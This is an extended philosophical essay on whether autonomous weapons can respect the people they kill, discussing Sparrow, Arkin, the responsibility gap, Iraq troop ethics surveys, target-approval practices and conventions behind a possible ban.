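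Answering for the decision is the most difficult condition. A model can write a justification to the dead man's family, perhaps a moving one, but it may have composed it afterwards, with little connection to what caused the choice. Even an honest account would not amount to taking responsibility. The Andersons, in their part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, say that ethical machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They welcome this because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

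Semler disagrees that responsibility requires feeling. She argues that a robot that helps a stranger because helping is right deserves praise, even though praise would not make it happy. By the same reasoning, a robot that wrongly killed someone could deserve blame even though blame would not hurt it. But correctly blaming the robot would probably not satisfy the grieving relative in Sparrow's argument about punishment, who might also want the killer to be sorry.

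If any part of respect has to be felt, it is probably answering for the death. A machine that met the other three conditions would weigh the sergeant's life before firing, so it would be strange to say that its decision had ignored him. It could respect him in how it decided and still be unable to answer for his death.

### Emotion-like states in language models

Engineers can look for functional emotions in a language model's internal activity as well as in its behaviour. For example, they can record the activity while the model reads stories about frightened people, then subtract the activity recorded while it reads calm ones, which leaves a pattern associated with fear. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model works on another task, and measure whether its choices change.

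A change would be evidence that the pattern helps to cause the model's behaviour. If the pattern affected the model much as fear affects people, it could reasonably be called a functional emotion. This evidence would be better than any from Arkin's simulation, where the designers wrote the guilt variable and decided what it would do.

Finding a representation of fear inside a model would not show that the model felt afraid. A model that learns to predict human writing needs some way to represent fear, because frightened characters act differently from calm ones. A novelist also represents her characters' fear, and she can do so without being afraid. Semler describes a more extreme case, the "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that works exactly as a human being does but feels nothing. It would scream and pull its hand away from a hot stove, and every test of how it worked would give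 the same result as for a person in pain. For the same reason, experiments of this kind could not prove that a model feels nothing either. Asking the model does not help much, since it has learned how people talk about their feelings.

An experiment on respect would also need to compare attacks on people with attacks on equipment. Suppose engineers strengthened a pattern associated with compassion, and the model then approved fewer attacks on soldiers. They would have to check whether it also approved fewer attacks on uncrewed guns. If approvals fell equally for both, the change would have made the weapon more cautious in general but no more respectful of people. If they fell only for soldiers, the target being a person would have affected the model's decisions, whether or not it felt anything about him.

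## Whether the machine or its commander does the killing

It makes sense to look for respect in a weapon only if the weapon, unlike a rifle, decides whom to kill. Sparrow raises this difficulty against his own argument. When he writes that no one decides whether the target should live or die, he treats the robot as the killer, which he admits is problematic unless the robot is a moral agent. One could equally well think of the robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another.

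### Killer or tool

If the autonomous aircraft killed the sergeant at the ammunition depot, there was no relation of respect between killer and victim, because the aircraft was not a person. But if the aircraft was only the weapon used by the officer who launched it, then the officer killed the sergeant, and the relation that matters is the one between the two men.

The officer did not know whom the aircraft would kill, but Sparrow thinks this does not rule out a relation of respect, because people who launch missiles or lay mines do not know whom they will kill either. He still thinks the officer wrongs the sergeant, but only because sending a robot to kill someone expresses disrespect by convention. He says in Ethics & International Affairs that there may be no relation between killer and killed with some weapons, but that more realistic ones may involve a relation of disrespect.

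Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes say it makes no difference to the victim whether a missile comes from an autonomous aircraft, a piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow replies that if the aircraft is the commander's means of killing, his weapon is the whole aircraft and not just the missile. Defenders who argue that the commander does the killing because the aircraft is only his tool cannot consistently leave the aircraft out when they describe the weapon he used.

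### What this means for moral emotions

Sparrow does not apply this choice to moral emotions, so what follows is an inference from his argument.

If the officer does the killing, respect depends on how he regards the people in the valley when he launches the aircraft, and the aircraft's inner states are irrelevant. A guilt variable might still save lives by switching off the bombs after an unexpected death, and the officer might show regard for bystanders by choosing an aircraft that has one. But the regard would be his, and he could show it just as well by choosing a smaller warhead.

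If the aircraft does the killing, its inner states matter only if they amount to real moral agency, because the missing relation is one between agents. Arkin's guilt variable falls far short of that. Felt compassion might also fall short, since a creature can feel for others without being able to answer for what it does. If Semler is right that a moral agent needs no feelings, a machine could stand in this relation without any emotions.

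Functional guilt therefore doesn't make the killing more respectful on either view. An engineer who disagrees would have to show that a weapon can be something between a tool and a moral agent, and that functional emotions matter for such a weapon. Sparrow has argued that this middle ground exists, but he thinks it makes the moral problem worse.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the decision was made. This applies to lawful killings as well as crimes, so the sergeant's family could ask for the same answers.

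When an autonomous weapon kills, there may be nobody who can be held responsible. Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn, and the political theorist Heather Roff later drew on his work when writing about weapons. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by considering who could be held responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers.

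He first considers the programmers. If they were negligent, they are to blame. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

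The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works only if the weapon's autonomy is just a kind of inaccuracy, but armies want autonomous weapons partly because they expect them to be more accurate than ordinary ones. He thinks autonomous weapons differ from shells because they choose their targets. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it, so blaming the officer would mean blaming him for something he did not control.

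That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He concludes that these weapons may be too autonomous for anyone else to be responsible for what they do, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. Child soldiers are in a similar position. Sending a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child could still decide to do something else. Responsibility is therefore hard to assign because the child can choose, not because the child is unreliable.

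If there is such a gap, it also undermines the view that the officer respects the people his weapon kills. Sparrow argues that the more advocates praise a weapon for making complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that the commander's intention reaches the target.

Sparrow has since become less confident in his argument about responsibility. He calls it controversial and suspects that it depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he uses in *Robots and respect*. He writes that some weapons now in development will probably have no agency.

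### Robillard and Burri deny the gap

Michael Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) that autonomous weapons leave no troubling gap in responsibility, whether or not they are agents in the morally relevant sense.

If an autonomous weapon is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, depending on what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from an unforeseeable fault in other equipment. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and it may have rights as well. Robillard favours the view that it is not an agent. He would judge a weapon's software as we judge an institution, because he sees no moral difference between a decision procedure run by a computer and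 one run by workers in an office building. He also thinks that talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous, because it gives designers and officers an excuse not to examine their own part in a death.

A case from Iraq supports him. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes software that used records of past attacks to choose the safest routes for convoys. It recommended a route on which American soldiers were then killed. Convoys had stopped using that route because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, so there had been no recent attacks on it and the software treated it as safe. Nobody chose that result, but a designer who asked why the attacks had stopped, or an officer who knew the area, could have foreseen it.

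Pfaff believes the gap is real in more complex systems. Some store what they have learned as connection strengths in a neural network, which people cannot read the way they read code. Such a machine might do unjustified harm even when it was working properly and its developer, manufacturer and operator had all done their jobs. He fears that people would then blame machines even when a person was at fault, and that the rules of war would decay because nobody enforced them.

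Robillard could call each such death an accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible. Yet if such deaths keep happening, the army can foresee more of them, even if it can't foresee who will die. Those who keep deploying the weapon are then responsible for taking that risk, which seems to close most of the gap in blame.

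Susanne Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, also denies that a decision to attack is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon makes it. One of her examples is a programmer who hides his software's "crucial unpredictabilities". Burri considers him reckless, and responsible for any unforeseeable wrongful harm that results, because he is passing off a very dangerous tool as relatively safe. The computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović (2023), in *A case for "killer robots"*, objects that this programmer knew about the danger, so the harm was not really unforeseeable. Arandjelović is right about the example, but an honest programmer would not leave a gap in responsibility either. He would warn the army, and an officer who launched the weapon anyway would be accepting the risk.

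Burri also considers holding the machine itself accountable, and points out that making wrongdoers suffer is not the only way to hold them accountable. Arandjelović answers that the alternatives, such as apology and remorse, also require a being that can feel. If so, a functional version of remorse, without feeling, would not make a weapon accountable.

Robillard's two options don't cover every case. In the abstract of *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. But a ten-year-old with a rifle makes genuine decisions and is not fully responsible for them. Robillard could say that the child bears a small share of the responsibility and the people who armed the child bear most of it. This is plausible, but it makes agency a matter of degree, so a weapon might also be a partial agent.

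Robillard and Burri give good reasons to think that someone can answer for what an autonomous weapon does. But a person can be to blame for a death without having respected the victim. A drunk driver is to blame for killing a pedestrian, though he never considered her. The dignity objection is also about whether the decision to kill gave the victim's standing its due weight, and finding someone to blame afterwards does not settle that.

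### A commander's policy in the machine

Perhaps a commander could express her respect for people through the detailed instructions she gives a weapon. Suppose she instructs an aircraft to attack only soldiers operating guns, to spare anyone running away or helping the wounded, and to spare a lone guard unless he is protecting an important target. The aircraft has no regard for anyone, but it follows her instructions exactly.

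Skerker and colleagues doubt that a weapon can break the relation between commander and target unless it is a full moral agent, and a full moral agent could stand in that relation itself. This supports the view that the commander does the killing. But they also argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. A commander may therefore kill enemy soldiers but cannot transfer that privilege to a robot.

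The second argument assumes that the commander has transferred her privilege to kill to the aircraft. But if her instructions determine whether a man should die, she keeps that privilege, just as a gunner does when he fires a shell. If she tells the aircraft to attack men operating guns and it finds some, the reason for their deaths comes from her, and she could explain it to their families without consulting the aircraft's records.

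It is different if the commander tells the aircraft to spare anyone who "poses no real threat". The aircraft then has to decide what counts as a real threat, and a man may die because of an interpretation she never considered and might have rejected. Her policy is still respectful, but it no longer explains why he died.

The middle case therefore only partly avoids Sparrow's choice. The commander can show respect for people she has never seen, but only to the extent that her instructions, rather than the machine's interpretation, determine what happens to them. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) treats these weapons as carrying out their programmers' decisions, but still objects to them because they replace human agency with artificial agency. This objection is strongest when the instructions leave the most for the machine to decide.

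Moral emotions could make this problem worse. If engineers gave the aircraft something like compassion, it would spare some people whom the commander's policy would have killed. But whether anyone else died would depend partly on whether he had triggered this response, and the commander might have no idea what triggers it. Arkin's guilt variable causes less trouble, because the commander can know in advance what it does.

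### Two commanders

In another hypothetical case, a major has watched a column of enemy tanks approach a bridge and has seen no civilians within two kilometres of it. She sends an autonomous weapon there for an hour to attack tanks. Elsewhere, a colonel sends a weapon, with which he will have no radio contact, to search a whole province for four days and attack any enemy forces it finds.

| | The major | The colonel |
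|---|---|---|
| What the commander knows about the targets | She has seen the column | Enemy units are somewhere in the province |
| What may change before an attack | Probably little | Units may surrender and refugees may return |
| What the weapon has to judge | Whether something is a tank | Who is an enemy, who is still fighting, and how much civilian harm is acceptable |
| What reason the commander could give a dead soldier's family | His column was about to cross the bridge | He belonged to the enemy's forces |

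The US Air Force's LOCAAS, a munition Sparrow described in 2007, comes between the two. Its designers meant it to search 33 square miles for targets such as armoured vehicles and missile systems, and to choose among three warhead configurations.

In a passage that Arandjelović quotes, Burri writes that a conscientious officer uses such weapons only where they can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. The major meets this condition. She does not know everything about the bridge, but as Pfaff observes, soldiers rarely know everything about a target area, and a rifleman cannot call back a bullet. It is natural to say that the major killed the tank crews, using the weapon to do it.

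The philosopher Kate Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls autonomous weapons "extensions of human will". She notes that most modern weapons separate a decision from its effect in time and space, and that commanders must know enough about how a weapon works to be responsible for using it. Her description fits the major well, but it fits the colonel less well because he wanted enemy soldiers to die but left the weapon to select which ones and to determine when an attack was worth the harm to others.

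Suppose the colonel's weapon kills a group of returning refugees on the third day. He is more to blame than the major would be for a similar mistake, because anyone could have foreseen that the province might change in four days. So Sparrow seems wrong, in this case, that blaming commanders becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. But he seems right that the commander's intention is less closely connected to the target, since the colonel's reasons explain less about why these particular people died.

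How long a weapon operates and how large an area it covers are only rough guides to how much it must judge. One that hunts submarines for four days in a stretch of ocean closed to other vessels may have less to judge than one that spends an hour in a city.

Functional guilt would matter more in the colonel's weapon than in the major's, because the colonel's has four days to repeat a mistake. Without radio contact, though, it might never register that it had made one. Either way, the colonel would have given the soldiers it killed on the fourth day no more consideration than those it killed on the first.

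## Whether human soldiers show the respect that machines lack

The colonel could have sent a company of soldiers to search the province. Critics of autonomous weapons assume that soldiers would at least have been able to see the people they met as persons. Arkin thinks soldiers in combat often fail to do so, and relies heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq.

### The 2006 survey

The US Army began sending teams to Iraq in 2003 to study the mental health of its troops. The fourth team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in the late summer of 2006 (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). It was the first team to ask about ethics, at the request of commanders in Iraq who wanted to improve training.

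The troops answered anonymously, rating some statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* quotes one of these statements: "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect." Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

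Arkin also reports that 17 per cent of the troops thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and that well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

The survey also asked how often the troops or their units had done certain things. A later study, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), reports the soldiers' answers and those from a similar survey in 2007.

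| Reported at least once | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |

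Harben reports that soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants. Arkin adds that ethical violations were more common among soldiers who had been through combat, particularly if they had lost a member of their team. This supports his case because a robot would not seek revenge for a dead teammate.

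The survey does not prove that anger caused the abuse, because soldiers in the most dangerous places have more reason to be angry and also meet more civilians in tense situations. Warner and colleagues found in a later sample that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted unethical behaviour. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it after they controlled for combat. They did not report a similar test for anger, so Arkin may be right about anger, but sending soldiers into less intense combat might also reduce the abuse.

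### What the survey can and cannot show

The 47 per cent figure does not mean that the other 53 per cent rejected dignity and respect for noncombatants. Some soldiers presumably chose the middle of the five-point scale. Others may have taken "dignity and respect" to mean politeness, which is hard to maintain when searching someone's house for weapons.

The U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), which reports the 2007 survey, cautions that nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local leaders and medical staff chose the participants, mostly from front-line companies, so the results did not represent all soldiers in Iraq. The army's researchers also considered the link between attitudes and behaviour "quite weak", so they concentrated on what soldiers said they had done.

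On the other hand, the true rates of abuse may be higher than the survey found, because some soldiers will not admit to their employer, even anonymously, that they kicked a civilian.

A bigger problem for Arkin's comparison is that the survey measured the wrong kind of conduct. An autonomous aircraft would replace a soldier's decision to shoot, but the questions about behaviour mostly concerned insults, damaged property and blows. A human pilot flying at the same height would not commit these abuses either. The two questions about rules of engagement are more relevant, but they do not show whether anyone died when a unit "modified" those rules.

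Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that does deal with killing. It found that all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. But these figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so if one man shot a prisoner in front of thirty others, all thirty-one would be included.

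The survey is nevertheless a problem for critics who say that a human decision-maker brings respect to the battlefield. Fewer than half of the troops agreed that civilians, whom soldiers have a duty to protect, deserve dignity and respect. The troops probably had no more respect for the insurgents who were trying to kill them.

### Whether soldiers can improve

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of the battlefield, "even when trained". The year after the 2006 survey, an American general in Iraq ordered a training programme that tests this conclusion. Officers showed their immediate subordinates scenes from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the soldiers in them should have done. The subordinates then taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the lowest rank. Each session took 60 to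 90 minutes.

Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who answered the questions before the training with 421 who answered about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 58.9 per cent.

The study had no comparison group of untrained soldiers, so other changes during those months may explain the drop in reported damage. The training may also have taught soldiers which answers their officers wanted. Still, the drop was large for such a short course. It suggests that the conduct of soldiers in 2006 is a poor benchmark for machines, because an army with the money to develop an autonomous weapon could also train its troops better.

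### Soldiers who would not shoot

Some soldiers have refused to kill enemies they could lawfully have shot. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the lines and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because such a man seemed to him "visibly a fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, had an Austrian officer in his sights but could not bring himself to shoot after the man lit a cigarette.

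Walzer accepts that the laws of war allowed soldiers to kill all these men. They had not surrendered and were not wounded, so there was no legal reason for Arkin's governor to spare them. The soldiers held back because of something they saw in the men themselves. The sergeant at the ammunition depot might have lived if a sniper had found him struggling with his trousers.

These stories show that fellow feeling can stop a lawful killing, but not that it often does. Writers recorded them because they were memorable, and soldiers who shot a bathing enemy had less reason to publish the story. The writers also had time to look and were in little immediate danger. Orwell admitted he had other reasons not to shoot, since he was a poor shot and was mainly thinking about getting back to his trench.

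Graves, however, handed the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who killed the bathing German. Because of his reluctance, Graves did not have to do the killing himself, but it did not save the German.

### Marshall's missing shots

If S. L. A. Marshall was right, restraint was far more common than these anecdotes suggest. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that most American infantrymen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy. According to Arkin, only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent could have done so. The proportion who fired did not vary with their experience, the terrain or the accuracy of enemy fire.

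The figures do not show why the men held their fire, though some later writers took them as evidence of a deep human resistance to killing. A rifleman may not fire because he is terrified, cannot see anyone or does not want to reveal his position. Arkin himself mentions the suggestion that soldiers felt alone on a battlefield of long-range weapons and that the enemy seemed like a phantom to them. If a soldier does not shoot because the enemy seems unreal, he is hardly showing the enemy respect.

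Marshall's figures may not be real. The military historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notes showed no sign that he had collected such statistics. A colleague who had accompanied Marshall to interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Some soldiers certainly held their fire, but the figure of 15 per cent cannot support a claim about how much soldiers respected their enemies.

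Arkin's use of the figure is also odd. He lists it among human failings on the battlefield, next to atrocities. A soldier who will not fire is a problem for a commander. But if any of these men held back because they did not want to kill another person, they had the scruple that critics say machines lack, and Arkin would be counting it against them.

### Approving targets that software proposes

Armies that use AI often keep a person in the process to approve each target. Schwarz and Renic describe computers suggesting up to 80 targets an hour, a rate that leaves an average of 45 seconds for each. In that time an officer might check that a vehicle is a tank, but could hardly learn who else was nearby, whether the attack was worth the harm to them, or whether it could wait.

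The journalist Yuval Abraham reported an even shorter time in a 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

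If the officer's account is accurate, he gave his targets very little of the consideration Asaro requires. A machine could check whether a target is male just as well. An officer who approves targets like this is close to Asaro's recruit pressing a button. Critics of autonomous weapons have good reason to condemn this practice too.

A short approval time is not always disrespectful, though. A gunner facing an attacker with a grenade has perhaps two seconds, but he may still be responding to that man and the threat he poses. An officer may approve a strike on a building in a moment after studying it for days. The objection to spending 20 seconds on a name from a list is that the officer had no other contact with the case. Short approval times also don't show that people are incapable of deliberating more carefully. An army that gave its officers ten minutes and rewarded them for rejecting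 doubtful targets might get real deliberation from them, but it would lose much of the speed it bought the software for.

Arkin argues that distance has a similar effect. He cites historians and psychologists who think that long-range weapons make soldiers less aware that they are killing people, and he says drone strikes controlled from Nevada enable "numbed killing". This weakens the case for keeping a distant human operator as a guarantee of respect. It also suggests letting those who approve attacks see more of the people they are about to kill, which doesn't require an autonomous weapon.

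### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender tests soldiers' respect for an enemy, and the law is clear that they must spare anyone who gives up. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to machines. In 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured pleas to the drone above him, The Wall Street Journal reported. The drone's crew dropped a note telling him to follow it, and he walked to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots in an attack without infantry.

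People controlled these machines and watched through the cameras. The man near Bakhmut was appealing to the drone's crew, and they understood him. His case supports Heyns's claim that the hope of appealing to an enemy's humanity survives in modern war, and shows that it can survive even when the enemy is several kilometres away. It doesn't show what an autonomous drone would have done.

The crew may also have had motives other than compassion, since prisoners can provide information and Ukraine can exchange them for its own captured soldiers. Brigades publicise the surrenders they accept, but not the ones their operators miss or ignore, so a few successful cases are weak evidence of how often operators spare people who try to give up.

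An autonomous weapon would have to recognise gestures of surrender itself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes the common objection that these weapons cannot pick up the subtle cues that separate a fighter from someone trying to surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) asks whether an army could ethically use a weapon with this defect. He thinks it could if the target had only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. Nobody can surrender to an artillery shell already in the air, so a missile that finds its own target ten seconds after launch may do little to reduce the target's chance to surrender.

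The aircraft that killed the sergeant at the ammunition depot had been out for six hours. If he had seen it coming and thrown down his rifle, killing him would have been unlawful, but a weapon that could not recognise surrender would still have killed him. Sparrow expects highly autonomous weapons, or those with a long time between release and impact, to remain controversial until they can reliably recognise surrender.

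Restricting such weapons to a closed-off area would not solve this. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that a boundary can keep civilians away from the weapon but does not make surrendering soldiers inside it any easier to recognise. Electronic surrender beacons might work better for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers, since a soldier whose beacon is broken or buried would have to signal surrender with his hands.

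Human soldiers also kill people who are surrendering, sometimes in revenge for dead friends. A soldier who recognises raised hands and shoots anyway commits murder, and he shows more contempt for his victim than a machine that shoots because it failed to recognise the gesture. But the victim had a chance of persuading the soldier, and would have had none with a machine that could not recognise the gesture.

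### Better than soldiers, or as good as soldiers should be

Arkin wants machines to do better than soldiers. Sparrow rejects this standard, and his example comparing two negligent civilian deaths for every ten combatants with three was aimed at it. He suggests that the standard is to commit no deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians at all. No soldier has to commit such an attack, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance even though soldiers seldom achieve it.

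He concludes that only someone who cares solely about the number of dead civilians could defend sending a machine that will probably break the rules. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would accept this description and ask what is wrong with it. At the rates in Sparrow's example, an army that killed a thousand enemy combatants would also kill three hundred civilians if it used soldiers and two hundred if it used machines. If it chose soldiers for the sake of a standard they would not meet, a hundred more civilians would die.

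Sparrow's argument also depends on using "expect" in two senses. People can expect perfect compliance from soldiers in the sense of demanding it, but the Iraq survey shows that they cannot predict it. Sparrow applies the predictive sense to machines. By that test, a commander could not send soldiers either, since she knows that some of them will probably break the rules.

Sparrow could answer that soldiers are responsible for their own crimes. If a commander trains and supervises her troops properly and one of them murders a civilian, the soldier bears most of the blame. A machine cannot be blamed, so more of the blame falls on her. This is a real difference in who has done wrong, but it would be strange for a commander to accept a hundred more civilian deaths so that other people would be to blame for them.

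Someone who isn't a consequentialist can also prefer the machines. Suppose everyone in a village faces a three in a thousand chance of dying if soldiers attack nearby, and a two in a thousand chance if machines do. The commander can justify using machines to each villager by pointing to that villager's own lower risk, without adding up deaths. The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and choosing the less dangerous weapon seems to be one.

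This argument works only if the machines lower the risk for everyone. They might kill fewer people in total but more plumbers, because their software mistakes pipes for rifles. A plumber could then fairly complain that the army had made his neighbours safer by putting him in more danger. The average number of deaths would not show this, so Arkin's hypothesis needs a more detailed comparison than he usually offers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* presents modern autonomous weapons, despite their limitations, as a further step towards less brutal warfare. Even if that is true overall, the plumber's complaint would still be fair.

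Sparrow's standard is more persuasive when applied to respect. If every soldier owes the enemy recognition respect, a soldier who kills without it does wrong, however many others do the same. Such failures are no reason to stop requiring respect, just as widespread lying is no reason to give up honesty. The critics therefore need to show only that soldiers can be respectful, not that most are, and Orwell's refusal to shoot is fairly good evidence that they can.

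But the critics' comparison is then somewhat less persuasive. An enemy who faces a human soldier has a chance of being respected, and that chance may be small if the soldier is angry, far away or working through a list at 80 names an hour. Replacing that soldier with a machine takes away less than the critics tend to suggest, and much less than replacing one who can see his enemy, has time to think and is not in danger.

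Arkin asks that machines outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". An army choosing between the two could field better soldiers than those surveyed in 2006, by training them as the general in Iraq did and giving them the software that would otherwise run the weapon, as Asaro recommends. If these soldiers killed no more civilians than the machine did, the army would have no reason to prefer the machine for its accuracy, and the enemy would still have whatever chance of mercy a human offers.

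## Whether public revulsion can support a legal ban

Sparrow's fallback argument is that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful even if the commander, not the machine, does the killing, because most people already see it that way. If he is right, public revulsion helps to show why the killing is wrong, and campaigners can appeal to it in legal arguments.

### Respect as a convention

Nagel acknowledged that convention partly determines what respect requires. For example, burning a body honours the dead in some societies and desecrates them in others.

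Sparrow's main example is the mutilation of corpses, which he thinks is wrong because it expresses profound disrespect for the dead person's humanity. What people count as mutilation may change, but the duty to treat an enemy's corpse with respect is much harder to revise.

Sparrow reasons about weapons in the same way. Soldiers may kill enemies by means that leave them burned or bleeding to death in the mud, but they must still treat them in ways compatible with respect, which depend partly on shared understandings. Sparrow cites a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people. He thinks the best explanation is that most people feel that exposing someone to death by robot treats them like vermin. If so, an officer who sends an aircraft after the sergeant at the ammunition depot disrespects the sergeant, even if the officer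 privately thinks well of him.

This version of the objection, unlike Asaro's, gives a machine's moral emotions an indirect importance. If people came to think that a weapon with functional guilt was a decent way to kill an enemy, then on Sparrow's account using it would express less disrespect, even though the weapon worked as before. This is hard to accept, because it implies that a manufacturer could make killing more respectful through advertising. Sparrow could reply that a shared understanding is more than a reaction to a slogan, and that people who learned what the guilt variable does might feel that the manufacturer had misled them.

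Sparrow concludes that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons as evil in themselves. He admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support the prohibition. He can also answer people who want to see the weapons in action before judging them. Because he objects to using the weapons and not to their effects, a good record in battle would not meet his objection.

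### How much weight a convention has

The philosopher Richard Dean examined Sparrow's argument in 2022. He agrees that violating a convention of respect is a reason against an act, but he thinks it is usually a weak one.

Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins had already replied to Sparrow that ethicists should not let public opinion decide the matter unless a sound moral distinction supports it. Dean agrees that some requests based on such opinion should be ignored, such as a nation at war asking its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent because it considers other races unworthy opponents. But Dean thinks Purves and Jenkins go too far. Suppose a nation asks its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper because it believes copper contaminates the soul. If other ammunition works equally well, the enemy has some reason to use it, even if the belief is mere superstition.

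Dean separates this symbolic respect from the deeper respect for persons that many philosophers treat as the basis of all morality. In some societies it is rude to touch a stranger with the left hand. A rescuer there should still use both hands to pull a stranger from a burning car, because saving her life shows her a more important kind of respect. An army could likewise use copper ammunition if this would end the war much sooner. Dean concludes that revulsion at autonomous weapons is a real reason not to use them, but that saving lives or resisting an unjust attack could easily outweigh it.

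Dean describes the wrong partly as disrespect towards the people who feel the revulsion, because it treats their feelings as unimportant. Sparrow is more concerned with the person who dies. A soldier who cuts off a dead enemy's ears wrongs the dead man as well as the newspaper readers who are appalled by the story. This makes the reason somewhat stronger than Dean suggests, but it does not defeat his argument, because the convention about left hands also protects the woman in the burning car herself.

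The law on corpses is strict, but most people would probably allow an exception to save lives. Suppose soldiers could find a hidden bomb only by unlocking a dead enemy's phone with his severed finger. Few would think they should let the bomb go off. If respect for the dead can give way here, a convention against killing by machine could also give way if machines spared many civilians. Sparrow's fallback therefore works best where soldiers or remotely piloted weapons could do the job with about the same loss of life.

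### When conventions change

Sparrow concedes in a note that revulsion may fade as autonomous weapons become a familiar part of war, as it did with artillery and submarines. His argument would then no longer hold. He suspects the opposite is more likely if states ban the weapons, because people have social and psychological reasons to keep a clear line between "us" and "them".

A ban might preserve the revulsion by keeping the weapons rare. But campaigners would need a reason to preserve it, and the convention does not provide one. They could say that if revulsion faded only because armies kept using the weapons, its fading would not show that it was mistaken. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to artillery, and few people now think armies should have given artillery up.

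Sparrow also writes that if the campaign succeeds, people will see it as having recognised truths that predate the ban. This is hard to reconcile with his note, which seems to make whether killing by machine is evil in itself depend on who wins the political argument. He can reduce this difficulty by saying that the duty to respect an enemy's humanity stays the same while the acts that violate it change. Chemical weapons, which he mentions, were also once widely accepted. But people who condemn chemical weapons can point to how the victims die, whereas the autonomous aircraft killed the sergeant instantly with a weapon that a human pilot might also have fired.

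### What surveys have found

Dean doubts that revulsion is as widespread as Sparrow assumes. In the 2013 survey, 39 per cent of respondents strongly opposed weapons that choose targets and fire without a human, and another 16 per cent somewhat opposed them. Nobody asked them why, and some may have distrusted the technology, opposed war in general, or disliked giving rich countries a further military advantage.

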